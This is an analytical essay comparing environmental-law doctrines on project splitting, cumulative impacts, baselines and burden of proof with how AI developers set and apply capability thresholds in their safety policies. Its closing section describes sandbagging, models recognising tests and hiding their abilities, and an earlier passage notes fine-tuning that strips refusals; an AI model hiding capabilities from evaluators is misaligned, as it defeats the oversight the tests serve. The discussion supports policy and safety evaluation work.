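Adding up training compute becomes awkward when another developer modifies the model. Suppose a small company downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it on legal documents, using another 10^22. Adding the two puts the new version far above the threshold, although the company contributed only about one part in 20,000 of the total. If every such version needed a full assessment, evaluators would spend most of their time on near-copies.

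A law could instead treat someone who modifies a model as the developer of a new one only if the modification used more than, say, a third of the original compute. That would spare the legal company. But the law must count modifications cumulatively. If each of three modifications adds 30 percent to the compute used so far, the total grows by a factor of 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3, or about 2.2, even though no single modification adds a third to the compute used before it.

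Compute is also a poor measure of a modification's effect. A little fine-tuning can remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, which may matter far more than a long training run on legal documents. A rule based on a share of compute therefore needs a second rule requiring anyone who removes safeguards or adds training in a dangerous field to reassess the model, however little compute they use.

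Distilled models expose a deeper weakness in the environmental test. A distilled model is a finished product with its own customers, so by the standards of *Taxpayers Watchdog* it looks like a separate project. But unlike a second subway line, it may inherit dangerous abilities from the larger model it was distilled from. If the larger model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and the smaller one took 2 × 10^25, a threshold of 10^26 applied to each model's own training would cover only the larger one, regardless of what the smaller one learned.

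Adding the larger model's compute to the smaller one's total would cover too much, because a tiny model trained on a few thousand of the larger model's answers would count as one of the biggest in the world. The *Laurel Heights* rule works better when one company makes both models. Companies usually plan a range of sizes, so the smaller versions are foreseeable, and the assessment of the largest can cover them. A short test of each smaller version could then confirm that it is no more dangerous than the largest. When another company distills the model, the original developer may not know, and the new model needs its own capability test.

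A unit defined as starting at a product's release leaves out models that a company uses only internally. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers some of these models. Anthropic promises to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has already publicly analyzed. Its regular risk reports must also cover internal models that could pose significantly greater risks of these kinds than earlier models, including at least any that it is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

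That is broader than a release-based rule, but the 30 days start only when Anthropic makes the determination. A company that decides slowly gets more time and may already be using the model. CEQA requires the study before approval, because the money and momentum behind a project grow over time and make its problems easier to ignore. A stricter AI rule would likewise require the analysis before internal use begins.

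Developers could also avoid a threshold by splitting training between affiliated companies. SB 53 already adds affiliates' revenue together, and their compute should be added together too. If one affiliate pretrains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and another continues training it with 4 × 10^25, the total should count as 1.2 × 10^26, regardless of which affiliate did which stage. The Irish forestry rule failed to prevent this kind of splitting because it added together only the land planted by or for the same applicant.

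Corporate control is still an imperfect test for a single undertaking. A startup that rents its chips from a large investor and trains on that investor's models might not legally be the investor's affiliate. A definition could also cover companies that jointly develop a model or share its weights. It probably shouldn't cover competitors that independently train similar models, even if their combined effect is serious, because they haven't split a single undertaking.

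### The comparison point

Many AI policies require a new assessment when a model is substantially more capable than an earlier one. Whether a release meets that test depends heavily on which earlier model it is compared with. Suppose a rule requires an assessment when capability doubles, the developer has fully assessed the starting model, and each release is 1.5 times as capable as the last.

| Release | Capability | Ratio to the last release | Ratio to the last assessed model |
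|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1 | – | – |
| First | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Second | 2.25 | 1.5 | 2.25, so assess |
| Third | 3.38 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Fourth | 5.06 | 1.5 | 2.25, so assess |

Compared with the last release, no model ever triggers an assessment, even after capability has grown fivefold. Compared with the last assessed model, every second release does. Smaller steps only delay the trigger. If each release is g times as capable as the last, the assessment comes at the first whole number of releases n for which

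g^n ≥ 2

That is the fourth release if each step is 20 percent, and the eighth if each is 10 percent. The developer gains nothing by dividing a big improvement into small ones, because the rule counts their cumulative total.

Real scores show the same effect. In Kaplan's comparison, which used Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130, Claude 3.6 Sonnet 132.9 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 140.5. Suppose that a gain of ten points required a new assessment and that Anthropic had assessed only Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Comparing each model with the previous release would trigger no assessment, because the gains were 2.9 and 7.6 points. Comparing each with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would trigger an assessment of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 10.5 points higher.

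Anthropic uses the safer comparison for what it calls off-cycle updates, the risk analyses it publishes between its regular reports. It must publish one when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than all the models for which it has publicly analyzed the relevant risks. The policy doesn't quantify "significantly", so the company decides how large the increase in capability has to be.

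A second weakness is that the policy counts a system card, the document a developer publishes to describe a new model and its tests, as an analysis. If every release has a system card with a short risk analysis, every release can become the new comparison point, and the rule again compares each model only with the last release. Only a full assessment should reset the comparison point, not a brief statement that a model is not much more capable than its predecessor.

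As a backstop, Anthropic also promises a full risk report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models, however small the steps between them. A rule against splitting is stronger with both a deadline and a capability trigger, because the deadline catches gradual change that a capability measure misses, and the trigger catches a large jump between deadlines.

### Keeping the unit from growing without limit

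Wide units have drawbacks too. Ireland told the CJEU that if tiny areas of bog needed assessments, the expense would end the traditional cutting of turf for household fuel. After the *Delaware Riverkeeper* ruling, Hunton's *DC Circuit Invalidates FERC Approval of Natural Gas Pipeline* predicted longer reviews and delays for existing and future pipelines. Every road in a highway network brings traffic to others. In an earlier case about widening an interstate highway in Maryland, the D.C. Circuit pointed out that if this were enough to require reviewing roads together, no road could be reviewed on its own.

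An AI company's models are even more tightly connected than the segments of a highway network. They share code, data and researchers, and one model may generate training material for the next. Under a literal reading of "connected actions", the company's entire research program would be one project that never ends. An assessment that large would always be out of date, and it could give a dangerous model only a paragraph in a report about dozens of harmless ones.

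Anthropic has found that assessing models too often can lower the quality of the assessments. Its earlier policy required a comprehensive assessment after every three months of accumulated improvements to a model's later training. In 2024 it extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had led teams to run frequent evaluations instead of developing more thorough tests and better methods. This explanation is plausible, particularly when good tests take months to design, although a company also has an interest in doing fewer assessments.

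Courts can use the test of independent utility to enlarge the unit assessed without including every related project. According to *NEPA and Transportation Decisionmaking*, a paper on how to choose the limits of a road project, a project has independent utility if it would be usable and a reasonable expense even if nobody made further improvements in the area. Environmental Law Reporter's *Indian Lookout Alliance v. Volpe* (1973) describes a dispute over 14 miles of highway that ended at a county line. The court held that the county line was not a sensible end point and ordered a study of the full 36 miles between two major highways. It did not require a study of the whole statewide program, which would have caused insurmountable cost and delay.

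For AI, a developer should have to show that a model is independent in its risks as well as its usefulness. If the case for a model's safety relies on tests of its parent, the two belong in the same assessment. Being a separate product should not exempt a model from this test if it has inherited its parent's knowledge of pathogens. The developer knows how it made the model, so it should have to justify where it draws the boundary of the assessment, as FERC had to in court.

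A developer could still do one full assessment of a base model and add a short supplement for each version, much as Los Angeles's transit planners first compared alternatives for the whole region and then studied their chosen route in detail. A version that differs only in its tone of voice could rely almost entirely on the base model's assessment. A version trained on virology papers would need new biological tests, but could probably reuse the rest. Anthropic's policy allows the company to analyze similar models together if it justifies the grouping.

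## Choosing the baseline and adding up small effects

A rule against splitting a project into parts catches a single developer who does so, but it doesn't cover ten unrelated developers who each add a little to the same danger. Each can truthfully report that its own contribution is small. If every assessment uses the current level of risk as its baseline, including what other developers have already added, none of them will record the total increase.

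An assessor therefore has to choose a baseline, the state of the world to measure an effect against, and decide whether to count the effect alone or together with everyone else's. The two choices are linked, because a baseline that already includes other people's contributions makes the next contribution look minor.

In 1978 CEQ required federal agencies to consider cumulative impacts. Its NEPA rules defined a cumulative impact as the effect of an action "when added to other past, present, and reasonably foreseeable future actions", whoever carried those out. An agency that wanted to sell timber, for example, had to consider earlier sales and private logging nearby. CEQ deleted the definition in 2020, restored it in 2022 and withdrew it with the rest of its rules in 2025. California's guidelines contain a very similar definition, and California courts have explained in two cases what it means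 for a threshold.

### A small share of a large problem

In 1985 a tire factory in Hanford, in California's San Joaquin Valley, was about to close. A power company proposed building a coal-fired plant next door to cut the factory's energy costs. The valley already had more ozone than the law allowed, and ozone caused nearly all the air pollution damage to its crops. The plant would emit nitrogen oxides and hydrocarbons, which react to form ozone. Its environmental impact report called these emissions insignificant because they were so small compared with those from the rest of the county.

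Stone (1990), in *Kings County Farm Bureau v. City of Hanford*, rejected this "ratio" theory for a California appeals court because it meant that the worse the air became, the less any new plant would matter. The court held that the environmental impact report should have asked whether any additional pollution was significant, given how serious the ozone problem already was.

Suppose the air can take 100 units of a pollutant before it becomes unhealthy, and a new plant would emit 2.

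| Existing pollution | New plant as a share of existing pollution | New plant as a share of the remaining room |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 50 | 4% | 4% |
| 95 | 2.1% | 40% |

The plant looks least important by the ratio theory just when it would use up the most of what is left.

The report also covered too small an area. It listed 30 energy projects in the middle of the valley, although the state attorney general's office said that about 116 more cogeneration plants were planned across the whole valley. The city knew that state air regulators wanted the entire air basin included, and the data were available. Nobody had proved that including the missing projects would show a worse combined effect. Stone held that the report was inadequate anyway, because otherwise an agency could avoid criticism by leaving information out.

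In 1998 California's Resources Agency revised its guidelines to let an agency disregard a "de minimis", or trivial, contribution if conditions would be essentially the same with or without the project. Davis (2002), in *Communities for a Better Environment v. California Resources Agency*, struck the provision down because it brought back the ratio theory. The opinion cites an earlier case in which traffic noise was already 72 decibels, above a recommended maximum of 70, and a project would have added about 3. An increase of 3 decibels roughly doubles the sound energy, even though it looks small next to 72.

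Davis also denied that one additional molecule of a pollutant is always significant. The threshold for a new contribution should fall as existing conditions get worse, but it doesn't have to fall to zero, and the opinion gives no formula for how far it should fall. As a practical alternative, a project may rely on an official plan, such as a regional air quality plan, that will avoid or substantially lessen the cumulative problem. This helps small contributors because the planners have already added up the effects of many sources. If there is substantial evidence that the project's contribution would matter despite the plan, the agency must still do the full study.

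### Two housing plans and one road

Ashdown Forest, in southeast England, has large areas of heathland that are vulnerable to nitrogen dioxide from traffic. The law required a full assessment of any plan likely to have a significant effect on the forest, alone or in combination with other plans. Natural England, the government's adviser on nature, said a plan could skip the full assessment if it would add fewer than 1,000 cars a day to nearby roads.

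Wealden District Council adopted a housing plan that would add 950 vehicles a day to the A26, which runs along the edge of the forest. A later joint plan by Lewes District Council and the South Downs National Park Authority would add 190. Each figure was below 1,000, but the total was 1,140. Lewes and the park authority nevertheless skipped the full assessment, and Wealden sued.

The defendants argued that the threshold was cautious enough to allow for combinations. Jay (2017), in *Wealden v SSCLG*, found no scientific basis for this. The government's lawyer had conceded that a single plan adding 1,050 vehicles would need a full assessment, so the judge saw no sense in exempting two plans that together added more. "The cars are the same and the nitrogen dioxide is the same," he wrote. He compared the plans to doses of poison. A million doses of nothing will not hurt a rat, but a dose at 95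 percent of the safe limit might if combined with another small dose.

Jay accepted that planners could sometimes ignore very small numbers. If each plan added 20 vehicles, it would take 50 plans to reach the threshold, and planners could reasonably conclude there would never be that many. This is a better test for a trivial effect than the ratio theory, because it depends on how many similar contributions are likely instead of how bad things already are.

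Deciding who had caused the excess was harder. Wealden had sued too late to challenge Lewes's adoption of the joint plan, so the judge could act only against the park authority, whose share of the 190 vehicles was just 49. There were two ways to do the sum:

- without Lewes: 950 + 49 = 999, which is below the threshold
- with Lewes in the baseline: 950 + 141 = 1,091, which is above the threshold before the park authority adds anything

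Either way, the park authority's 49 vehicles did not push the total over 1,000. Jay accepted the arithmetic but held that this was too narrow a view of causation. The law required the planners to add all three contributions and proceed to the next stage if the total was likely to be significant, regardless of whose vehicles took it over 1,000.

After the judgment, at least one neighboring authority became much stricter. Mid Sussex District Council concluded in a note on the forest that, until there was new guidance, it should exempt only plans that added no net traffic. That avoids the error in *Wealden*, but a plan adding five cars a day would need further study, which is close to the one-molecule rule that Davis had rejected in California.

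### The Dutch nitrogen program

The Netherlands tried to manage the total nitrogen deposited across the whole country. Many of its nature reserves receive more nitrogen than their plants can tolerate, much of it from livestock. Under a program that began in 2015, a farm or building project generally needed no permit if it would deposit no more than 1 mole of nitrogen (14 grams) per hectare per year on a protected site. Below 0.05 moles, it did not have to notify the authorities either. The government expected cleaner farming to reduce the total, and it allocated part of that future reduction to new projects. When a site's allocation was nearly used up, the permit threshold there fell from 1 mole to 0.05.

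In May 2019 the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, annulled the program. It relied on a 2018 CJEU ruling that a state can exempt small deposits only if it is certain that they will not harm the protected sites. The Dutch government could not show this, because it had allowed deposits by counting on future reductions that might never happen.

The ruling held up thousands of construction projects and left thousands of farmers and other businesses that had relied on the exemption without a valid permit. The government lowered the daytime speed limit on motorways to 100 kilometers an hour to make room for other emissions. In 2021 it exempted the building phase of construction projects, on the grounds that its emissions were small and temporary. The Council of State struck down that exemption too, in a 2022 case about a carbon storage project in Rotterdam.

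Until December 2024, companies needed no new permit if their new plans stayed within the emissions their old permits allowed, even if they were not actually producing all of those emissions. A farm with a half-empty barn could therefore have doubled its actual emissions without a new permit. The Council of State then ruled that companies could no longer use the old permit's limit as the baseline to avoid applying for a new one.

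In January 2025 a court in The Hague ordered the Dutch state to bring nitrogen deposits below the harmful level in at least half of the area of nitrogen-sensitive nature by the end of 2030. The same year, the government proposed a new lower limit of 1 mole, this time because computer models can't reliably trace smaller deposits to a particular source. Even if that is true of the models, deposits too small to trace can still do harm when there are thousands of them.

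### *Seven County* and what remains of cumulative review

American federal law has moved in the opposite direction. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a Utah oil railway, the Supreme Court reduced how much an agency has to study beyond the project under review. In the opinion, Kavanaugh (2025) described the ruling as "a course correction of sorts".

The 88-mile line would connect the Uinta Basin to the national rail network. Oil producers there send thick, waxy crude over mountain roads in heated trucks. A railway would let them sell much more of it, mainly to refineries on the Gulf Coast. The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new railways, studied the effects of building the line and running trains on it, and estimated that the extra oil could account for between 0.04 and 0.1 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The upper figure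 is about as much as Ireland emits. But the Board did not fully analyze the extra drilling and refining, because it regulates neither. A Colorado county and several environmental groups sued, and in 2023 the D.C. Circuit held that the Board should have studied these foreseeable effects more closely.

All eight justices who took part voted to reverse. Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, gave two reasons. First, judges must defer to an agency's reasonable choices about what to study and in how much detail. Second, NEPA is about the "proposed action", so an agency need not study the effects of a separate project, even if that project will foreseeably follow. The case for leaving out those effects is stronger when the agency has no power over the separate project. But the proposed project's own effects can count even if they appear far away or years later, as when runoff harms fish many miles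 downstream.

Kavanaugh added that a gap in an environmental impact statement doesn't necessarily invalidate a project's approval. A court needs some reason to believe that the agency might have rejected the project if it had studied the missing effects.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by two colleagues, agreed with the result on narrower grounds. Railways must carry any goods on reasonable request, so the Board could not lawfully reject a line because of what customers would do with the cargo. Studying harm that the Board had no power to prevent would not have helped it decide. On this view, an agency with wider powers has a wider duty to study. One Board member had dissented from the approval because he believed the Board did have the power to refuse.

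The ruling leaves the status of cumulative effects unclear, since, as WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026) notes, the Court did not specifically address them. Causing another project is different from adding to its effects. The Board didn't have to study new oil wells merely because the railway would encourage them. But suppose soil from the railway's embankments washed into a river that existing wells had already polluted. The soil would be the railway's own effect, and how much it mattered would depend on the state of the river. An agency could take this into account by describing the river as it is, without assessing each well, and nothing in the majority's reasoning seems to excuse it from doing so.

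Paterson (2026), in *After Cumulative Effects*, is more pessimistic. He argues that the Court now asks what the agency regulates instead of what is foreseeable, and that this erodes cumulative review. The loss is greatest for fossil fuel infrastructure, whose worst effects often occur at wells or refineries. According to ACOEL, an association of environmental lawyers, the D.C. Circuit has since allowed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to end its review of one pipeline at a border facility and ignore separate projects on either side.

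The legal case for cumulative review is stronger when one agency is responsible for several projects in the same place. The law firm Perkins Coie describes a case in which the Ninth Circuit faulted the Forest Service for leaving a related forest restoration project out of its analysis, even though the agency had enough information to include it. An agency can less easily rely on *Seven County* to leave out its own project, because it can hardly claim that someone else is responsible for it.

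The ruling would be a bad model for AI law. If each developer could ignore models outside its control, nobody would have to consider the combined danger. In the Utah case, other agencies had authority over the wells and refineries, but in AI there is often no other agency with authority over other developers' models.

### Three baselines for an AI model

Suppose that 30 percent of novices given a new model succeed at a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task. How much the model helped them depends on what the comparison group is allowed to use.

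| Comparison group uses | Success rate without the new model | Improvement with the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8% | 22 points |
| The best models of 2023 | 12% | 18 points |
| Today's public models | 28% | 2 points |

If the capability threshold were a 5-point improvement, the new model would cross it under either of the first two comparisons but not under the third.

Comparing a new model with a baseline without AI measures everything that AI has contributed, but this baseline is increasingly hard to test. Search engines now give AI-written answers, and students who have always worked with a chatbot may do worse without one than students did before chatbots existed. That would exaggerate the new model's benefit.

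A baseline fixed to a particular year is easier to reproduce. Anthropic suggests the best models of 2023 for its threshold on novel weapons, while OpenAI uses the tools of 2021. Because the baseline doesn't change as models improve, small gains will eventually add up and cross the threshold. This works only if evaluators can still run the old models, so developers have a reason to preserve them. The baseline also becomes less realistic each year, since attackers in 2026 are not limited to the tools of 2021.

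Today's public models are the right comparison for predicting what one more release would change, but every release raises this baseline for the next one. If a developer's last model is already public, the developer can treat the danger from that model as part of the baseline, much as the Dutch farms measured their new emissions against their old permits.

A developer that uses this baseline also has to choose carefully which public models to include. A rival's model with effective safeguards gives an attacker much less help than an equally capable model that anyone can download and modify. The developer should compare its model against the help attackers can get from public models, rather than against the highest score any public model has achieved.

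### Ten small additions

Imagine ten companies that each release one model. Each release adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, compared with the world just before it. The rule requires strong safeguards for any model that adds at least 1 point. Every model passes, and together they add

10 × 0.2 = 2 points

which is twice the amount that the rule treats as unacceptable from a single model. Comparing each model with its developer's last fully assessed one, which works against splitting, doesn't help here because each company has released only one model.

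A 1-point limit on the total would catch the problem at the sixth release, which would raise the total from 1.0 to 1.2. The sixth company would object, correctly, that its model was no worse than the other five. The same was true of the park authority's 49 vehicles. A limit on the total therefore needs a rule for dividing the allowed amount among companies, or those that release first will use all of it.

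The additions sum correctly only because each is measured against a world that contains the earlier models. If all ten companies used the same starting date, adding their figures could overstate the danger, because an attacker who has one capable model gains little from nine similar ones. Cars are simpler, since each emits its own nitrogen dioxide. On the other hand, every additional model is another chance for a safeguard to fail. If each of ten models independently had a 5 percent chance of a serious flaw in its safeguards, the chance that at least one had such a flaw would be

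1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

An attacker needs only one model, so a regulator can't simply add up ten companies' risk estimates. But it can't treat the tenth model as harmless either.

### How company policies treat marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what other available AI systems already pose. In its earlier policy, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level. It made only a limited allowance for marginal risk, in a footnote saying that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer crossed a capability threshold without equivalent ones. In February 2026 it replaced its promise with two lists, one of measures it plans to take regardless of competitors and another of stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. It says it can't commit to taking the stricter measures on its own.

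Anthropic still promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is limited. It must disclose more if it decides that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high and uses marginal risk as part of its justification for going ahead. Its risk report must then explain:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
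- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- what benefits, if any, come from continuing
- what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation

The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy normally approve these reports. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses some of the board's members, must also approve the report.

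These requirements are useful because outsiders can challenge a written comparison. But the company itself decides whether the industry-wide risk is high and whether marginal risk played a major or minor role. A company that wanted to avoid a board vote could present marginal risk as one of several reasons.

Anthropic also makes commitments that depend on its competitors. The first two in the table apply only to "highly capable" models, which are those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

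| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, delaying as needed |
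| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic has made no specific commitment to delay in that case, though it says it would strongly consider pausing. This may be both the most likely situation and the most dangerous one. It is also when a company faces the most pressure to continue.

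OpenAI's 2025 framework covers it more directly. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguard requirements for that kind of risk. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

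The last condition sets a very low minimum if the other developer has no safeguards. The condition about overall risk is the stronger protection, but it tests marginal risk, so ten companies could each pass it while together making the total risk much higher.

The two policies also differ in what happens when a company doesn't know what its competitors are doing. OpenAI has to confirm a competitor's behavior before it relaxes its safeguards, so they stay in place while it is unsure. Anthropic's commitments to delay apply only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and it admits that it will often lack this information. Without it, Anthropic may go ahead. OpenAI's approach is the safer default because companies know little about one another's unreleased models.

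### Whether one developer's restraint matters

One argument for considering marginal risk is that no single company controls the total risk. If one of the ten companies withheld its model, the added risk would fall only from 2 points to 1.8. If its model duplicated what attackers could already download, withholding it would not reduce the risk at all, and doctors, programmers and other users would lose a useful product. Anthropic adds that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on advanced models.

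In her concurrence, Sotomayor similarly reasoned that the Board did not have to study harm it had no power to prevent. A developer likewise can't recall a rival's published model, so it may seem pointless to hold the developer responsible for a danger it can't prevent.

However, all ten companies can make this argument. Each would be right that its own 0.2 points made little difference, but the total would still be 2 points. The argument also has the same flaw as the ratio theory in *Kings County*, because the more dangerous a company's rivals become, the less its own models seem to matter.

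An AI company also differs from the Board in that it is usually free to withhold a model, whereas the Board believed that the law did not let it reject the railway. By Sotomayor's reasoning, that freedom should give the company a greater duty to consider the consequences. The company may also help to create the race it describes, since each release gives its rivals a reason to hurry, and it has a financial interest in believing that those rivals will not stop.

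How much the argument justifies depends on the obligation. It is a weak reason to skip testing, since testing is a relatively light burden and the results are useful whatever competitors do. It is also a weak reason to go without safeguards, unless attackers can easily get the same help elsewhere. It is strongest against withholding a model, because withholding is the most burdensome obligation and may achieve the least.

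A sensible policy would therefore use two baselines. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021, would determine whether a model had crossed the threshold and needed testing, disclosure and safeguards. The second baseline, today's public models, would be used only to decide whether to withhold the model. A company that uses the second baseline to justify a release should have to show that attackers can already get the same ability from a model that lacks effective safeguards and can't be recalled.

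### Who could keep an industry-wide total

No developer can keep track of the total by itself, because it can test its rivals' public models but can't see their unreleased ones or how often their safeguards fail. In *Kings County*, the city's report left out information about other power plants that the valley's air pollution control districts could have supplied. The equivalent of those districts for AI would be a regulator or an independent body with access to every major developer.

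The European Commission's AI Office is probably the closest existing candidate. It supervises providers of the most capable general-purpose models sold in the EU, and can demand documents and evaluate the models. Under SB 53, California's emergency services office receives reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of developers' assessments of the risks from using their models internally. But the law doesn't cover efficient models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and a total that left them out could omit much of the danger. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the technical expertise to test models, but it would need a legal right to the information.

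Anthropic itself recommends that third parties decide which developers must provide risk analyses and whether their safety arguments are adequate. It wants countries to align their standards so that developers have no incentive to look for the weakest ones. Until governments set up such a system, auditors or standards bodies could do some of this work by agreement with the companies.

Nobody can yet measure catastrophic risk as exactly as vehicles on a road, so an official total would have to start with things people can count. A regulator could record how many available models exceed each capability threshold, which of them anyone can download, how long expert testers need to defeat the safeguards on the others, and how many serious incidents occur. If the total worsened, the regulator could lower the threshold at which a new model needs stronger safeguards, as Davis recommended for polluted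 air. It could also publish an industry-wide safety plan and let developers who followed it rely on it instead of each calculating the combined risk.

The regulator should count only protections that already work. For example, a government might approve riskier models today because it expects companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen all their orders within two years. If the screening came late, the models would already be public, and nobody could suspend them the way a Dutch building permit can be suspended. The regulator would also have to decide how much room to leave for later developers. Wealden's housing plan used 950 of the 1,000 vehicles allowed on the A26, which left 50 for all its neighbors.

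## Deciding whether a threshold has been crossed

A company can set a threshold's level, unit and baseline and still not know whether its new model has crossed it. The evidence is usually incomplete, so the outcome often depends on the burden of proof. Suppose one company must treat a model as dangerous only when tests prove that it is, while another must treat a model as dangerous until tests prove otherwise. With the same threshold and the same inconclusive test results, the first could decide to release its model and the second could decide not to.

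### Four standards in environmental law

Environmental courts use several standards to decide whether a project needs a full study. The usual one in American federal law is the hardest for a project's opponents to meet. A judge can overturn a finding of no significant impact (FONSI) only if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious", which roughly means that the agency ignored something important or gave reasons that don't make sense. In the 1980s the D.C. Circuit asked whether the agency had identified the relevant concerns, taken a "hard look" at them and made a convincing case that the effects were insignificant. An agency that has done so wins even if the judge would have decided differently.

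In the Ninth Circuit, opponents need only raise "substantial questions" about whether a project may do significant harm. In *Ocean Advocates*, the Army Corps of Engineers had approved a larger refinery dock without an EIS. Opponents argued that the dock would attract more tankers and so make an oil spill more likely. The court ordered an EIS because the Corps had not convincingly answered whether traffic would rise, a question the court did not decide itself. This standard may not survive intact, since the Supreme Court told judges in 2025 to defer more to agencies.

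California sets a lower threshold. In *No Oil, Inc. v. City of Los Angeles* (1974), the city had allowed an oil company to drill test wells in Pacific Palisades without an environmental impact report. The state's supreme court held that an agency must prepare a report whenever somebody can fairly argue, from substantial evidence, that a project may have a significant environmental effect. Under this "fair argument" test, substantial evidence includes facts and expert opinion based on facts, but not speculation. If opponents have such evidence, the agency must prepare the report even if it has more evidence on its side, because the report's purpose is to weigh the two.

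The easiest standard to meet comes from the EU's habitats directive, the law behind the Ashdown Forest and Dutch nitrogen cases. In *Waddenzee* (2004), two Dutch conservation groups challenged licenses for mechanical cockle fishing in the Wadden Sea, a protected tidal wetland. The CJEU held that authorities must assess a project unless they can exclude a significant effect on the site "on the basis of objective information". Missing data can therefore trigger an assessment, because without it authorities may be unable to exclude such an effect. The English Court of Appeal later limited this in *Boggis* (2009), holding that an objector must produce credible evidence of a real rather than hypothetical risk.

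Suppose that one qualified expert predicts serious harm from a project and three others disagree.

| Standard | What triggers the full study | Result in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Deference to a FONSI | The agency's reasons for skipping the study don't hold up | No study, if the agency explained why it preferred the three |
| Substantial questions | Opponents raise a serious doubt that the agency fails to answer | Depends on how well the agency answers the one |
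| Fair argument | Opponents have substantial evidence of possible harm | Study |
| *Waddenzee* | Authorities can't exclude harm from objective information | Study |

Under the habitats directive, doubt is enough to stop a project as well as to trigger an assessment. After the assessment, authorities may approve the project only if no reasonable scientific doubt remains that it will leave the site unharmed, with an exception for overriding public interests. This requirement is why the Dutch nitrogen rulings held up so much construction.

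### The precautionary decisions of 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic had to decide which safeguards to put on a new model, Claude Opus 4. Its policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 required tighter security for model weights than ASL-2, and stronger filters to stop the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The policy allowed Anthropic to release a model with ASL-2 safeguards only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. In one planning exercise, people who used Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as people who had only the internet.

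Anthropic had ruled out that any of its earlier models had crossed the threshold. It could not rule this out for Opus 4, so it activated ASL-3 on May 22 without concluding that the model had crossed it. The policy provided for a follow-up assessment in parallel with the upgrade, so the safeguards did not have to wait for a definite answer.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer. It treated the system as having High capability in biology, while acknowledging that it lacked definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

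Anthropic's decision resembles *Waddenzee* in that the company acted because it could not rule out the danger. OpenAI's is closer to the fair argument standard, under which some credible evidence of danger is enough to trigger obligations. The companies also had different amounts of discretion. OpenAI's framework defines its High level by what a model can do, so OpenAI could arguably have waited for proof. Anthropic's rule favored caution, although the company itself judged what counted as "sufficiently far away".

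By September 2026 Anthropic no longer had to base its decision about this threshold on doubt. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. That doesn't prove that Opus 4 could, but it suggests that the 2025 decision was at worst too early. For novel weapons, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of the threshold, and it kept the biological safeguards from its previous model. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic now acts whenever it cannot rule out a capability or only when it thinks the capability is likely.

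Under Anthropic's current policy, the burden of proof grows with the danger. Anthropic recommends that developers argue that their AI systems are safe as soon as sabotage by a misaligned system is "plausible". At first the argument may be simple and rely mainly on what the system can't do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, developers will probably also need evidence about the system's behavior and the controls on it. Anthropic concedes that companies may differ widely on what makes a good safety argument.

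### Why a passed test may prove little

A capability test measures what a model did under particular conditions, which may be much less than it can do. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for bringing out a model's full ability. A model with a clumsy prompt, no software tools or a small computing budget will usually score lower than it would for a determined user. Refusals can also lower the score, so developers often test a version they have trained not to refuse.

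Even good elicitation won't help if the test is too easy. Evaluators call a benchmark saturated when models solve nearly all of it. It can then no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) discusses METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a human engineer around 12 hours. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because few tasks were hard enough to challenge the model. If the threshold were 32-hour tasks, evaluators couldn't tell from this result whether the model had crossed it.

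By June the problem was worse. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's ability, but could not establish one. METR still thought that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on the trend in earlier models, a small amount of information from Anthropic, and cases where Mythos 5 had misread nuanced instructions or chosen poor measures of success. These grounds are reasonable, but METR's conclusion is a judgment rather than a test result.

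A model may also recognize a test and hide what it can do, which evaluators call sandbagging. A model that suspects a test may still do its best. But Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so evaluators can't assume that a low-scoring model was unaware of the test.

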